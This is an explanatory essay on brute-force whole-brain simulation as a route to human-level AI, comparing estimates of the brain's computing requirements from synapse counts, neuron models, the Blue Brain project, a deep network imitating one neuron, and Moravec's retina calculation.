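# Brute-force whole-brain simulation as a route to AI: how much computing power it would take

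## What the claim says and what it assumes

Brute-force whole-brain simulation is a proposed route to human-level artificial intelligence. It would reproduce a human brain on a computer by calculating the behaviour of its many parts, without first having a theory of how those parts together produce intelligence. Most AI researchers instead design or train programs for the tasks people do, without requiring them to work like a brain internally. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares such programs to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than a bird's feathers and muscles.

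A common argument for brute-force whole-brain simulation as a route to AI is that it becomes practical once computers exceed the brain's own computing power by a factor of ten to a hundred. Comparing two numbers is not enough to check this, because "the brain's computing power" has two quite different meanings and the argument depends on several premises that this short version omits.

### Neurons, operations and levels of detail

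The brain works largely through neurons, cells that receive signals, combine them and pass signals on. When the combined input to a neuron crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a fibre towards other cells. Neurons act on one another at junctions called synapses, which vary in strength. Experience changes these strengths, and the brain stores much of what it learns this way. BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain* gives the brain 100 billion neurons and trillions of connections, and concludes that copying someone's memories would mean copying the entire network.

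Computer speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) per second. Earlier writers use "ops" or MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which are close enough for rough comparison. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a surplus of ten to a hundred times is one or two orders of magnitude. That is small for this subject, since the estimates Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, gathered for the computing power needed to run a brain differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude.

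Much of that spread comes from the level of detail, meaning the smallest thing a simulation represents. The technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels. Level 1 is conventional AI, with no neurons in it, and the rest range from brain regions down to quantum physics.

| Level | What the simulation represents |
|---|---|
| 2 | Whole brain regions and the links between them |
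| 3 | Populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Neurons that fire spikes, with synapses that change |
| 5 | Parts of neurons, with their ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7–9 | Proteins, protein complexes and their positions inside the cell |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, then quantum interactions |

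The computing power and data required rise steeply down the table, while the understanding required falls, because the physics of small things is simpler than the function of a brain region. The brute-force route exploits this trade-off. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an example from vision. A program that detects edges in an image can do the job of a few hundred neurons efficiently, but only because somebody worked out what those neurons do. Simulating each neuron separately would take more computing power, "maybe a lot" in his words, and would rule out clever shortcuts, but nobody would have to discover the efficient algorithm for edge detection or for any of the brain's other functions at that scale. Given good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, he wrote, the rest would be a straightforward network simulation.

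A simulation in this broad sense need not be a good one. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the word emulation for a model that has all the relevant properties of the original, so that its internal causes and effects work the same way, and call a model with only some of those properties a simulation. The term emulation comes from computing, where software that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory and the operations on them but ignores the voltages in its circuits. A brain emulation's behaviour would have to stay within the range that the original might have shown under the same noise. It would not have to match the original spike for spike, since brains are noisy and probably chaotic. Only an emulation would achieve what the claim describes, and even a very large simulation can fall well short of that.

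### The argument with its premises written out

Dettmers (2015), a critic of the reasoning, summarizes it as the claim that if we can simulate a human brain, human-like intelligence will soon follow. A bolder version appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* (WBE is whole brain emulation and AGI is artificial general intelligence), which argues that supercomputers already exceed several published estimates of the brain's computing power and that we are now waiting only for advances in neurobiology.

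The factor of ten to a hundred has no traceable author. The nearest wordings in the older literature concern other things. Sandberg, in his contribution to the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), thought Moravec's figure for the brain might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small", which is a correction to the estimate and not a surplus on top of it. Moravec himself, in a passage that Grace quotes, placed the biggest supercomputers of his day within a factor of a hundred of the power to mimic a human mind. There the factor measures a shortfall. The argument as a whole is therefore a reconstruction from parts that different people supplied:

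1. The brain's behaviour comes from processes that a computer can reproduce.
2. Some level of detail is enough, and anything finer makes no difference to what the brain does.
3. Simulating a brain at that level has a finite computing cost.
4. Computing power of ten to a hundred times the brain's makes the attempt practical.
5. Scientists can obtain the wiring and the other parameters that a simulation at that level requires.
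6. A faithful simulation would be as intelligent as the original.

If all six premises hold, human-level AI by simulation becomes practical when hardware reaches the surplus. People who state the claim briefly usually give only the premise about the surplus. Sandberg and Bostrom, who spell out their assumptions with some care, have no similar premise and assume only that a computer able to run the simulation could be built in practice.

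The claim depends heavily on the premise that some level of detail is enough, which Sandberg and Bostrom tie to what physicists call scale separation. A physicist can predict the behaviour of a laser from a few large-scale quantities without tracking individual atoms, but nobody can predict the large eddies in a turbulent fluid without calculating the small ones. Whether the brain is more like the laser or the fluid is an empirical question. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, so small disturbances can grow, but this does not show whether disturbances inside a neuron also matter. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two hoped for something coarser, and two thought that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. If no level coarser than atoms were enough, Sandberg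 and Bostrom think whole brain emulation would probably be infeasible, however much surplus computing power was available.

Once the level of detail is fixed, it is nearly trivial that a simulation would need only a finite amount of computing power. The important question is whether anyone can say how much. The University of Manchester's *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, a proposal for building such a machine, acknowledges that the processing power "can only be guessed" and bases its figure on an assumed ten instructions for each connection.

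Emulation requires less understanding of the brain than ordinary AI does, but it still requires some, so "without understanding the brain" is too strong a description of what the route promises. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that ordinary AI needs algorithms to replace nearly everything useful that a brain does, while an emulation needs models only of what brain cells do for brains, which is to take in signals, change state and send signals out. Hal Finney pointed out in the mailing-list thread *No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads* that the shapes and positions of neurons are useless without knowing how neurons operate and change over time. His correspondent agreed that this knowledge was needed and expected neuroscientists to acquire it within thirty to fifty years. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that emulation requires some functional understanding,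 if only to recognise which data are relevant.

The Lifeboat Foundation essay aptly calls this approach "Blind Replication". One can copy a device part by part without knowing why it works, and the brain already exists to be copied, whereas an AI program would still have to be written. But someone copying blindly cannot safely change anything, and may not be able to tell why a copy has failed. More hardware does not obviously help, because a simulation with the wrong synaptic strengths would still be wrong on a computer a hundred times faster.

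Moravec was confident in hardware but did not expect this route to prevail. He wrote that simulations of entire animal nervous systems might arrive in the coming decades, but he thought three things would slow their use: the amount of computing that fine-grained simulation needs, the difficulty of modifying a copied design that is poorly understood, and ethical problems as simulations approach human scale. He preferred to develop robots step by step, and added that nobody really knows how hard the neural route is.

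### Two meanings of "the brain's computing power"

A brain does not execute floating-point operations, so nobody can measure its speed in FLOP/s directly. Researchers instead estimate how powerful a computer would have to be to do one of two jobs in the brain's place.

A functional estimate is the computing power that an efficient program would need to match what the brain achieves. Carlsmith sought an estimate of this kind for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and consulted more than thirty experts. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, his answer is conditional on having "the right software", which he says may be very hard to create. A simulation estimate is the computing power needed to calculate the behaviour of the brain's parts at a stated level of detail, however inefficient that is.

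Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gives a functional estimate of about 10^14 operations per second, which assumes programmers can replace groups of a thousand neurons with efficient code, and a simulation estimate of about 10^17, which assumes they must simulate every neuron individually. Multiplying the functional estimate by the factor of a hundred gives 10^16, a tenth of the simulation estimate. Someone who combines Bostrom's functional estimate with another author's factor could therefore announce that the threshold has been passed when, by Bostrom's simulation estimate, computers are still too slow to simulate the brain.

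If the factor multiplies a functional estimate, it has to cover the inefficiency of copying neurons without knowing what they compute. On Bostrom's figures, that takes a factor of a thousand, not a hundred. A simulation estimate already includes this inefficiency, so a factor of one is enough, and anything more is spare capacity for running faster, running several versions at once, or adding detail. Added detail can quickly use up that capacity. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom estimated that a simulation with more realistic neurons would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, some two hundred times his earlier neuron-level figure.

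The functional estimate is lower because it assumes efficient replacements for thousand-neuron modules. Bostrom pointed out that designing these replacements requires knowing what the modules do, a difficulty that short versions of the claim omit. Unless researchers can learn this without first building a whole brain, he noted, the lower estimate applies only after someone has already reached human-level AI by full simulation. The simulation estimate is therefore the relevant one for the brute-force route, and the functional estimate describes what a later programmer with more knowledge might achieve.

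Functional estimates can still be useful. Grace described two extremes. At one, the brain uses simple algorithmic ideas, and human-level AI follows soon after someone assembles enough hardware and tries a little. At the other, the brain relies on major algorithmic ideas we haven't discovered, and replacing them with raw computation would take unimaginable warehouses of machines. She thought the truth probably lay in between. Kurzweil was as optimistic about hardware as anyone, but he still held in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* that speed and memory "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence", since their organisation matters at least as much. Simulation is a proposal to get that organisation by copying it from the brain.

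### Copying an adult or raising an infant

A simulation could copy either a particular adult brain or a generic young one. The first approach, which is better known and which enthusiasts call uploading, scans the brain in detail and runs the result. Sandberg and Bostrom count it a success if the emulation resembles its original more than it resembles any other brain and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. The second approach builds a young brain with the wiring typical of the species and lets it learn. It succeeds if the simulation shows the full range of human behaviour and has the full human capacity for learning, without any particular person's memories.

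In a 1997 paper, Bostrom argued mainly for the generic version. It would need the brain's learning rules, an adequate initial structure and plentiful sensory input, which he proposed to provide with cameras, microphones and robot limbs. He argued that the initial structure might be fairly simple because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is flexible. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If much of the adult brain's specialisation comes from experience, builders would not have to specify it in advance.

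The two versions depend on different assumptions. Copying an adult requires data on the strength of each synapse in one person's brain, but the learning has already happened. A generic brain doesn't need most of that data, but its builders must get the learning rules right, and an error there might show up only after a long upbringing. Speed also matters more for a generic brain, because it has to grow up. Twenty years of development could take two if the simulation ran ten times faster than a real brain, but cameras and robot limbs in the real world would not keep up, so the builders would have to simulate its surroundings too. The generic version is also less of a brute-force method than it looks. Bostrom wanted to learn the brain's basic principles and put them on a computer, "without necessarily modelling the brain in any biologically realistic way", which is close to ordinary AI research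 inspired by neuroscience.

### Whether a simulation would think

Some critics dispute the argument's first and last steps. An essay in The New Atlantis, written after IBM researchers announced a "cat-scale" simulation in 2009, treats as open questions whether the mind is a computation and whether a computer running the right program would be a mind or be conscious. A physicist replied in the comments that the brain is a physical system, and that a computer can simulate a jet engine even though the engine is not a computer. He thought it unlikely that the brain relies on exotic quantum effects, but said a quantum computer could simulate them if it did. The essayist answered that it is not settled whether computable functions capture all of physics. That is true, but it gives no particular reason to think that any uncomputable part affects what people say and do, and Sandberg and Bostrom need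 only the weaker assumption that it does not. On consciousness, they point out that an emulation could fill an ordinary human job without any strong metaphysical assumption being true, and that only the claim about its inner experience requires one. This reply seems sufficient for a route to AI, because a simulated brain that could prove theorems and hold a conversation would be intelligent in the relevant sense whether or not it felt anything. The essay's practical objection is more damaging. It was not known whether small errors in modelling the basic unit would cancel out as noise or add up to wildly different behaviour.

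## Estimates from counting neurons and synapses

The most common way to estimate what a brain simulation would cost is to count the brain's parts and multiply by how busy they are:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

The product of the first two factors is the number of synapses. Multiplying by the third gives the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second, and multiplying by the fourth gives the number of arithmetic operations per second. Physiologists can measure the first three factors, at least roughly, but not the fourth, because it depends on the equations a programmer chooses to represent a synapse.

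Kurzweil did this calculation in a 1992 magazine column, Bostrom in 1997, and Steve Furber in the 2004 University of Manchester proposal.

| | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Signals per second | Cost per signal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 10^11 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 10^11 | 5,000 | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| University of Manchester | 10^11 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 instructions | 10^17 |

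Bostrom rounded his result down by more than half, to 10^17. Furber wrote that neurons fire at "a few 10s of Hz" (hertz, or events per second), but his total of 10^16 signals per second corresponds to 10 Hz.

The three products lie within a factor of thirteen of one another, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because two large differences mostly cancel. Kurzweil assumes a tenth as many synapses as Furber and a firing rate twenty times as high. The estimates also measure the computation per signal in different units. Bostrom's 5 bits measure how much information a signal carries, and he treats each bit as an operation. In 1996 the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas instead divided his estimate of 10^14 bits per second by 64, the number of bits in a supercomputer's number, to get only about 10^12 operations per second. The same division would cut Bostrom's figure to 4 × 10^15.

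Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collected about ten estimates of this kind, ranging from roughly 10^12 to 10^17. He found that they use nearly the same method and differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. They are therefore not independent evidence, because a flaw in the basic method would make them all wrong.

### How often neurons fire

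The older estimates are weakest on the firing rate. A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 per second. Even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so seldom that ordinary recording could miss them.

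The brain's energy supply sets a firmer limit on how often neurons fire, since every spike uses energy. Carlsmith relies on calculations by Lennie (2003), who put the average rate in the human cortex at 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 if he deliberately underestimated the energy each spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Multiplying this by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second across the brain.

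At one spike per second, with the other assumptions unchanged, Kurzweil's total falls to 10^14, Bostrom's to 2.5 × 10^15 and Furber's to 10^16. At 0.1 spikes per second, each total falls by another factor of ten.

The older figures are partly defensible if their third factor is the number of simulation steps per second rather than the firing rate. Bostrom explained in a note that his 100 signals per second corresponds to running the simulation in steps of 10 milliseconds. A program that recalculates every synapse at every step does the work whether or not a spike has arrived, so the computing power it needs depends on the length of the step, not on the firing rate. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which is a thousand to ten thousand times the number of spike arrivals.

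Programmers can avoid most of this computation by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. In a large cortical simulation published in 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when something happened there. This shortcut is sound if nothing important changes at a synapse between spikes. That seems reasonable for passing signals on, but it is less obviously true of learning, since some models of learning include chemical quantities that keep changing between spikes.

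It is also unclear how short the time steps should be. Bostrom thought one millisecond would do for nearly everything, with stereo hearing as a possible exception, and he declined to raise his estimate tenfold for it because his other inputs already seemed too high. Neurons in an owl's auditory system do distinguish timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Carlsmith cites a 1998 result that poses a bigger problem for the one-millisecond step. Even with very simple model neurons, steps of a thousandth of a millisecond were necessary, under at least some conditions, to reproduce how a large network synchronises. Other researchers use one-millisecond steps to run networks of similar neurons that recognise written digits. The step length needed may depend on whether the aim is to do a task or to reproduce the network's activity, and a brute-force simulation has to reproduce the activity.

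### How much arithmetic a spike needs

Carlsmith calls his version of this approach the "mechanistic method". He asks how much computation it would take to capture the signals that cells send one another, because he reasons that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing those signals. He divides the work into passing spikes across synapses, determining when neurons fire, and learning, and estimates the computation needed for each.

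His minimum for a spike crossing a synapse is one operation. The spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which a computer can represent as a single addition. Eight bits of precision would probably be enough, since measurements suggest that a synapse stores only a few bits. His maximum is 100 operations, which is high enough to include an estimate of 40 by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who wanted to follow the electrical response at the synapse as it rises and decays over about 20 milliseconds. Multiplying this range by 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

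Firing decisions might look negligible, because the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. But a program may have to check every neuron at every time step, and that makes up the difference. Carlsmith compares several models:

- The simplest adds up a neuron's inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive. At a hundred checks per second, 10^11 of these neurons need 10^13 FLOP/s.
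- The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich designed a pair of equations that imitate many of the firing patterns of real neurons for 13 operations per millisecond. A brain of them needs about 10^15.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, calculates the currents through different kinds of ion channel. It takes 120 operations for every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 for the whole brain.

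The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists disagree about how the brain learns. The classic rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps three to five operations per update. The method engineers use to train artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike arrival, which keeps his estimate for learning within the same range. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals or the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

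The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is a loose estimate, and he does not add up the three budgets rigorously because their ranges are too arbitrary to justify it.

Because this is a functional estimate, he could leave out anything that probably makes no difference to performance. Someone who copies a brain without understanding it is less able to judge what to leave out. The top of his range is therefore a better guide than the bottom for a simulation of spiking neurons. Even the top covers very little below the level of the single neuron.

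### What finer detail costs

For finer levels, the standard reference is still Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 table. These are some of its main entries, numbered as in the earlier list of levels.

| Level | What the simulation has to calculate | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| 4 | Every spiking neuron and every synapse | 10^18 |
| 6 | Currents, voltages and chemical concentrations in each part of each neuron | 10^25 |
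| 8 | The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| 10 | The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The computing power needed at each level is the number of things simulated, times the operations each one needs per step, times the number of steps per second. All three tend to rise as you move down the table, which is why the jumps are so large. To go from spiking neurons to electrophysiology (level 5), for example, a programmer divides each neuron into compartments with separate voltages, gives each compartment equations for its ion channels, and shortens the time step because those channels open and close quickly. Adding chemistry means tracking the concentrations of many substances in every compartment. At the molecular levels, the number of objects to simulate grows enormously.

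Carlsmith considers the figures very rough, and he noticed that the entry for spiking neurons does not fit the method used elsewhere in the table. That method would multiply 10^15 synapses by 10 operations each and 1,000 steps per second, giving 10^19 operations per second. The table also counts operations for every synapse at every step, which explains how Carlsmith's estimate for a brain of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons can be only 10^17, even though they are more detailed than simple spiking neurons.

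The estimates at the bottom of the table vary even more. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain simulation project, suggested in 2018 that a real-time molecular simulation would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. That is far beyond any existing machine, yet more than thirteen orders of magnitude below the 2008 figure for single molecules. The two figures probably refer to different kinds of molecular simulation, so the phrase "the molecular level" does not specify a definite amount of computing power.

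In computing power, the Oxford workshop's moderate-sounding preference for levels 4 to 6 stretches from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

The memory required also grows with the level of detail, since a program has to store every quantity it updates. At the spiking level, Furber allowed one byte for the strength of each synapse, or 10^15 bytes in total, which would have cost $100 million at 2004 prices. Izhikevich estimated that storing the synaptic strengths in his own brain-scale simulation would take 10,000 terabytes, ten times Furber's figure. He did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

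Bostrom argued that processing speed would be a tighter constraint than memory, because a synapse passes about 100 signals a second and stores fewer than 100 bytes. His argument depends on the high firing rate. If a synapse receives at most one spike a second, and each spike takes one operation, then storing even one byte per synapse requires at least as many bytes of memory as operations per second. Correcting the firing rate downward therefore lowers the FLOP/s estimate but makes memory relatively more important. Carlsmith's estimates do not include this effect because he assumes that memory and communication are adequate, though he warns that in practice they are often the bottleneck.

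### Scaling up from Blue Brain

Bostrom's 2005 postscript scales up the computing requirements of a planned simulation instead of building an estimate from assumptions about synapses. The Blue Brain project planned to simulate a rat-sized cortical column of 10,000 neurons, with realistic branching shapes and active ion channels, joined by 10 to 100 million synapses. The team intended to run it in real time on a computer capable of 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom scaled this up to a whole brain to get his figure of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

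The arithmetic does not match the number of neurons he uses elsewhere. Dividing 22.8 × 10^12 by 10,000 gives 2.28 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron. His total of 2 × 10^19 is correct for 10^10 neurons, but the figure in his own paper is 10^11, which gives 2 × 10^20. He may have had only the cortex in mind, which contains some 10 to 20 billion neurons, but he wrote of "the entire brain". The corrected extrapolation is about two thousand times his original estimate, rather than two hundred.

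Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because it is based on the capacity of the machine the team planned to use, and nobody had yet counted the operations the simulation performed. The simulation would need half as much computing power if it left half the machine idle, and more if it missed its real-time target. Bostrom thought that a successful Blue Brain would provide hard evidence of an upper bound on the computing power needed for human intelligence. But the simulated tissue would have to function like real tissue, which running at the intended speed does not guarantee.

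### Dettmers's estimate and Byrnes's reply

Dettmers objected in 2015 that counting spikes leaves out most of what neurons do. His main example was the dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own. These open channels in neighbouring branches and so make it more likely, or occasionally less likely, that the whole cell will fire. Only a few laboratories could attach instruments to anything so small, and he dated the evidence that dendritic spikes matter for information processing to 2013. He concluded that a single neuron resembles a small multi-layer neural network, and he set out a longer multiplication:

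8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 steps per second × 10,000 synapses × 5 recent steps × 250 dendritic branches × 5 recent steps = 1.075 × 10^21

Dettmers regarded this as a lower bound, because it leaves out the proteins and genes that also alter how a neuron responds. His inputs are inconsistent, because he gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, or little more than a hundred per neuron, while the formula assumes 10,000 per neuron.

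Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”*, assessed each factor in the formula. He accepted the number of neurons and the 200 steps per second, and he did not dispute the 10,000 synapses per neuron, although he had seen estimates of 2,000 to 3,000. He rejected most of the other factors.

He objects mainly to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches. That implies a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. The synapses on one dendrite can affect a distant branch only through their combined activity. A program can therefore work through the synapses, combine the results branch by branch, and pass the totals on towards the cell body. This replaces Dettmers's 10,000 times 250 calculations with 10,000 plus 250.

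Byrnes makes a similar point about time. Dettmers counts every combination of five recent moments at the synapse with five at the branch, a factor of 25. Byrnes would store the neuron's present state and update it at each step, which carries the effects of the past forward with little extra computation. Finally, most synapses at any given moment have been silent for hundreds of milliseconds, and skipping them reduces the computation by about another factor of ten. Altogether, he arrives at about 50,000 times less computation than Dettmers. He asks readers not to treat this as his own estimate, since he is only arguing against Dettmers's number.

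Carlsmith gives a toy calculation that supports the first objection. He assumes a neuron with 1,000 inputs and counts one operation for an addition and ten for a non-linear step, such as deciding whether a threshold has been passed. Without dendrites, the neuron needs 1,010 operations. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which adds up 100 of them and applies its own threshold before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more branches than inputs, so the total can grow by a factor of at most about eleven. One of the experts he consulted did not accept the argument. Carlsmith also points out a gap in it. If a program handles synapses only when spikes arrive but has to check every branch each millisecond, several hundred branches could still raise the number of operations several hundredfold.

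One reader commented under Byrnes's post that Dettmers's analysis becomes much more reasonable if the goal is whole brain emulation and not AI in general, which is partly right. Byrnes's objections to the arithmetic apply equally to an emulation, because adding up signals along a neuron's dendritic tree doesn't require knowing what the neuron is for. But his reply to the complaint about proteins and genes doesn't apply to an emulation. He notes that biology may need a bewildering circuit of neurons to produce a regular rhythm, whereas a programmer can write a sine function in one line. A programmer can make that substitution only after learning that the circuit's purpose is to keep a rhythm, and brute-force simulation is meant to work without such knowledge.

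The figure of 10^21 is therefore a bad estimate of the computing power needed to run the model that Dettmers described. The correction does not address his broader worry that spiking models leave out important processes. Dettmers has said that he stands by the post and now considers human-level AI physically impossible on classical computers. In a note added in December 2025, Byrnes withdrew many details of his introduction but wrote that he was more confident than ever in his criticism of the formula.

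### A deep network trained to imitate one neuron

Better evidence for a high computing requirement comes from an experiment that Beniaguev, Segev and London published in 2021. They took an existing, very detailed computer model of a large neuron from layer 5 of the cortex and fed it random patterns of synaptic input. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model neuron would fire and what its voltage would be. A small network could not do this, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each could, and it accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage.

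The researchers traced the difficulty to NMDA receptors, which are found at many synapses and whose effect depends on the local voltage. When they removed the currents these receptors produce, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated that the first layer performs about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond and the other six layers about 3.4 million combined. The total rounds up to 10 million per millisecond, or 10^10 per second. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately doubles this to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is close to Dettmers's figure.

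This result does not show that the brain needs this much computing power. The researchers called their network's size an upper bound and made their data public so that others could look for a smaller one. Even if predicting a neuron does take a large network, the neuron may not be able to do everything the network can. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but cannot do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living neuron of this type to recognise handwritten digits, as a seven-layer network can. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that the neuron could learn the task.

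Extrapolating to 10^11 neurons by treating each one as a large cortical neuron probably overstates the total computing power needed, perhaps by a factor of several. About 80 percent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few synapses.

The experiment is also encouraging for brute-force simulation, because the deep network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated. Carlsmith roughly guesses that simulating every neuron with the detailed model would take 10^24 FLOP/s, so using the network instead would cut the computation by a factor of about a thousand. Building the network did not require understanding what the neuron contributes to the brain. A simulator might model each type of cell in full once, train a substitute that needs less computation, and use it for every cell of that type. The substitute would inherit any mistakes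 in the original model, and the network in this experiment does not learn as a neuron does.

### Which input matters most

The number of neurons hardly affects the estimate, since 86 billion and 100 billion give practically the same answer. The number of synapses per neuron is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the choice between counting spikes and counting time steps changes the estimate by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. The choice of neuron model has a much larger effect. The simplest model requires 100 FLOP/s per neuron and the deep network requires 2 × 10^10, a difference of more than eight orders of magnitude, and including chemistry in the simulation would require even more.

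Counting cannot settle that choice. The obvious test is whether a simple model predicts what a real neuron does, and the results so far are mixed. In one study that Carlsmith lists, a simple spiking model with a moving threshold predicted about 60 percent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, and 82 percent for another type. The experimenters injected current at random into the cells. Tests of this kind usually inject it into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites, the most disputed part of the problem. Nobody knows whether 60 percent is good enough, because that depends on what the neuron's spikes are for, and neuroscientists cannot say that for most of the brain.

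Without a decisive test of how much biological detail is needed, experts rely on their views about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the biology and ask for evidence that a detail can safely be left out. The first approach is reasonable for someone who wants to build a machine that performs the brain's tasks and can check whether it does. Builders of a brute-force simulation must take something closer to the second approach, since they do not claim to know which details matter.

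A similar count applied to a computer chip can greatly overstate the computing power the chip delivers. The V100, a graphics processor widely used for AI in the late 2010s, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14, so the count is too high by a factor of 200,000. When enthusiasts simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, transistor by transistor, the simulation ran at a thousandth of the original's speed on a computer with a clock a thousand times faster, so it needed about a million times as many clock cycles. Carlsmith argues from these examples that counting synapses may greatly overstate the computing power needed for the brain's tasks. However, someone who copied a chip without understanding it would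 still need the extra computing power, because they would have to simulate every transistor.

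## Estimates from what the brain achieves and from physical limits

Converting a synapse count into FLOP/s requires deciding how many operations each signal counts as. Other estimates avoid that decision by starting from something easier to measure, such as how well a program does the job of one part of the brain, or how much energy the brain uses.

### Moravec's retina calculation

The best-known estimate of this kind starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose it because it was one of the best understood pieces of nervous tissue, and because roboticists had written programs that did a similar job on video images. The retina has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million of them, the ganglion cells, send fibres down the optic nerve to the brain. Each fibre, as Moravec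 explained in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), carries signals about one small patch of the image, indicating how the light there differs across space or changes over time. He counted each of these signals as one detection of an edge or of motion. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

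The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying an estimate of 10^9 instructions per second for the retina by this ratio gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec based the figure of 100 instructions on his experience of writing vision programs, and Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected it to be accurate. Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. Moravec acknowledged that people can still detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, so the rate of ten images a second could be too low by a factor of five.

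A larger doubt is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neuroscientists have since catalogued many other functions. The retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day. No vision program of the 1990s did all of this. The programs Moravec listed could track a white line at 1 MIPS (10^6 instructions per second), follow a road at 100 MIPS, and build a coarse three-dimensional picture of their surroundings at 1,000 MIPS, his figure for the retina. He had matched a single operation and multiplied it by a million, which is weaker evidence than a program that could replace a retina. His data ended at about 10,000 MIPS, four orders of magnitude below his figure for the brain.

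Scaling by volume is also questionable. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Sarpeshkar, the engineer whose synapse model Carlsmith used, gives it an area of 25 square centimetres and a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. On those measurements the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and the total falls to 4 × 10^12. Sandberg, in his 1998 commentary, objected to using volume at all, because the two tissues are built differently, and preferred to count neurons. The brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, which would make the total 10^12. Moravec's figures imply 10 instructions per second for a neuron in the retina and 1,000 for a neuron elsewhere in the brain. He defended the difference by saying that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.

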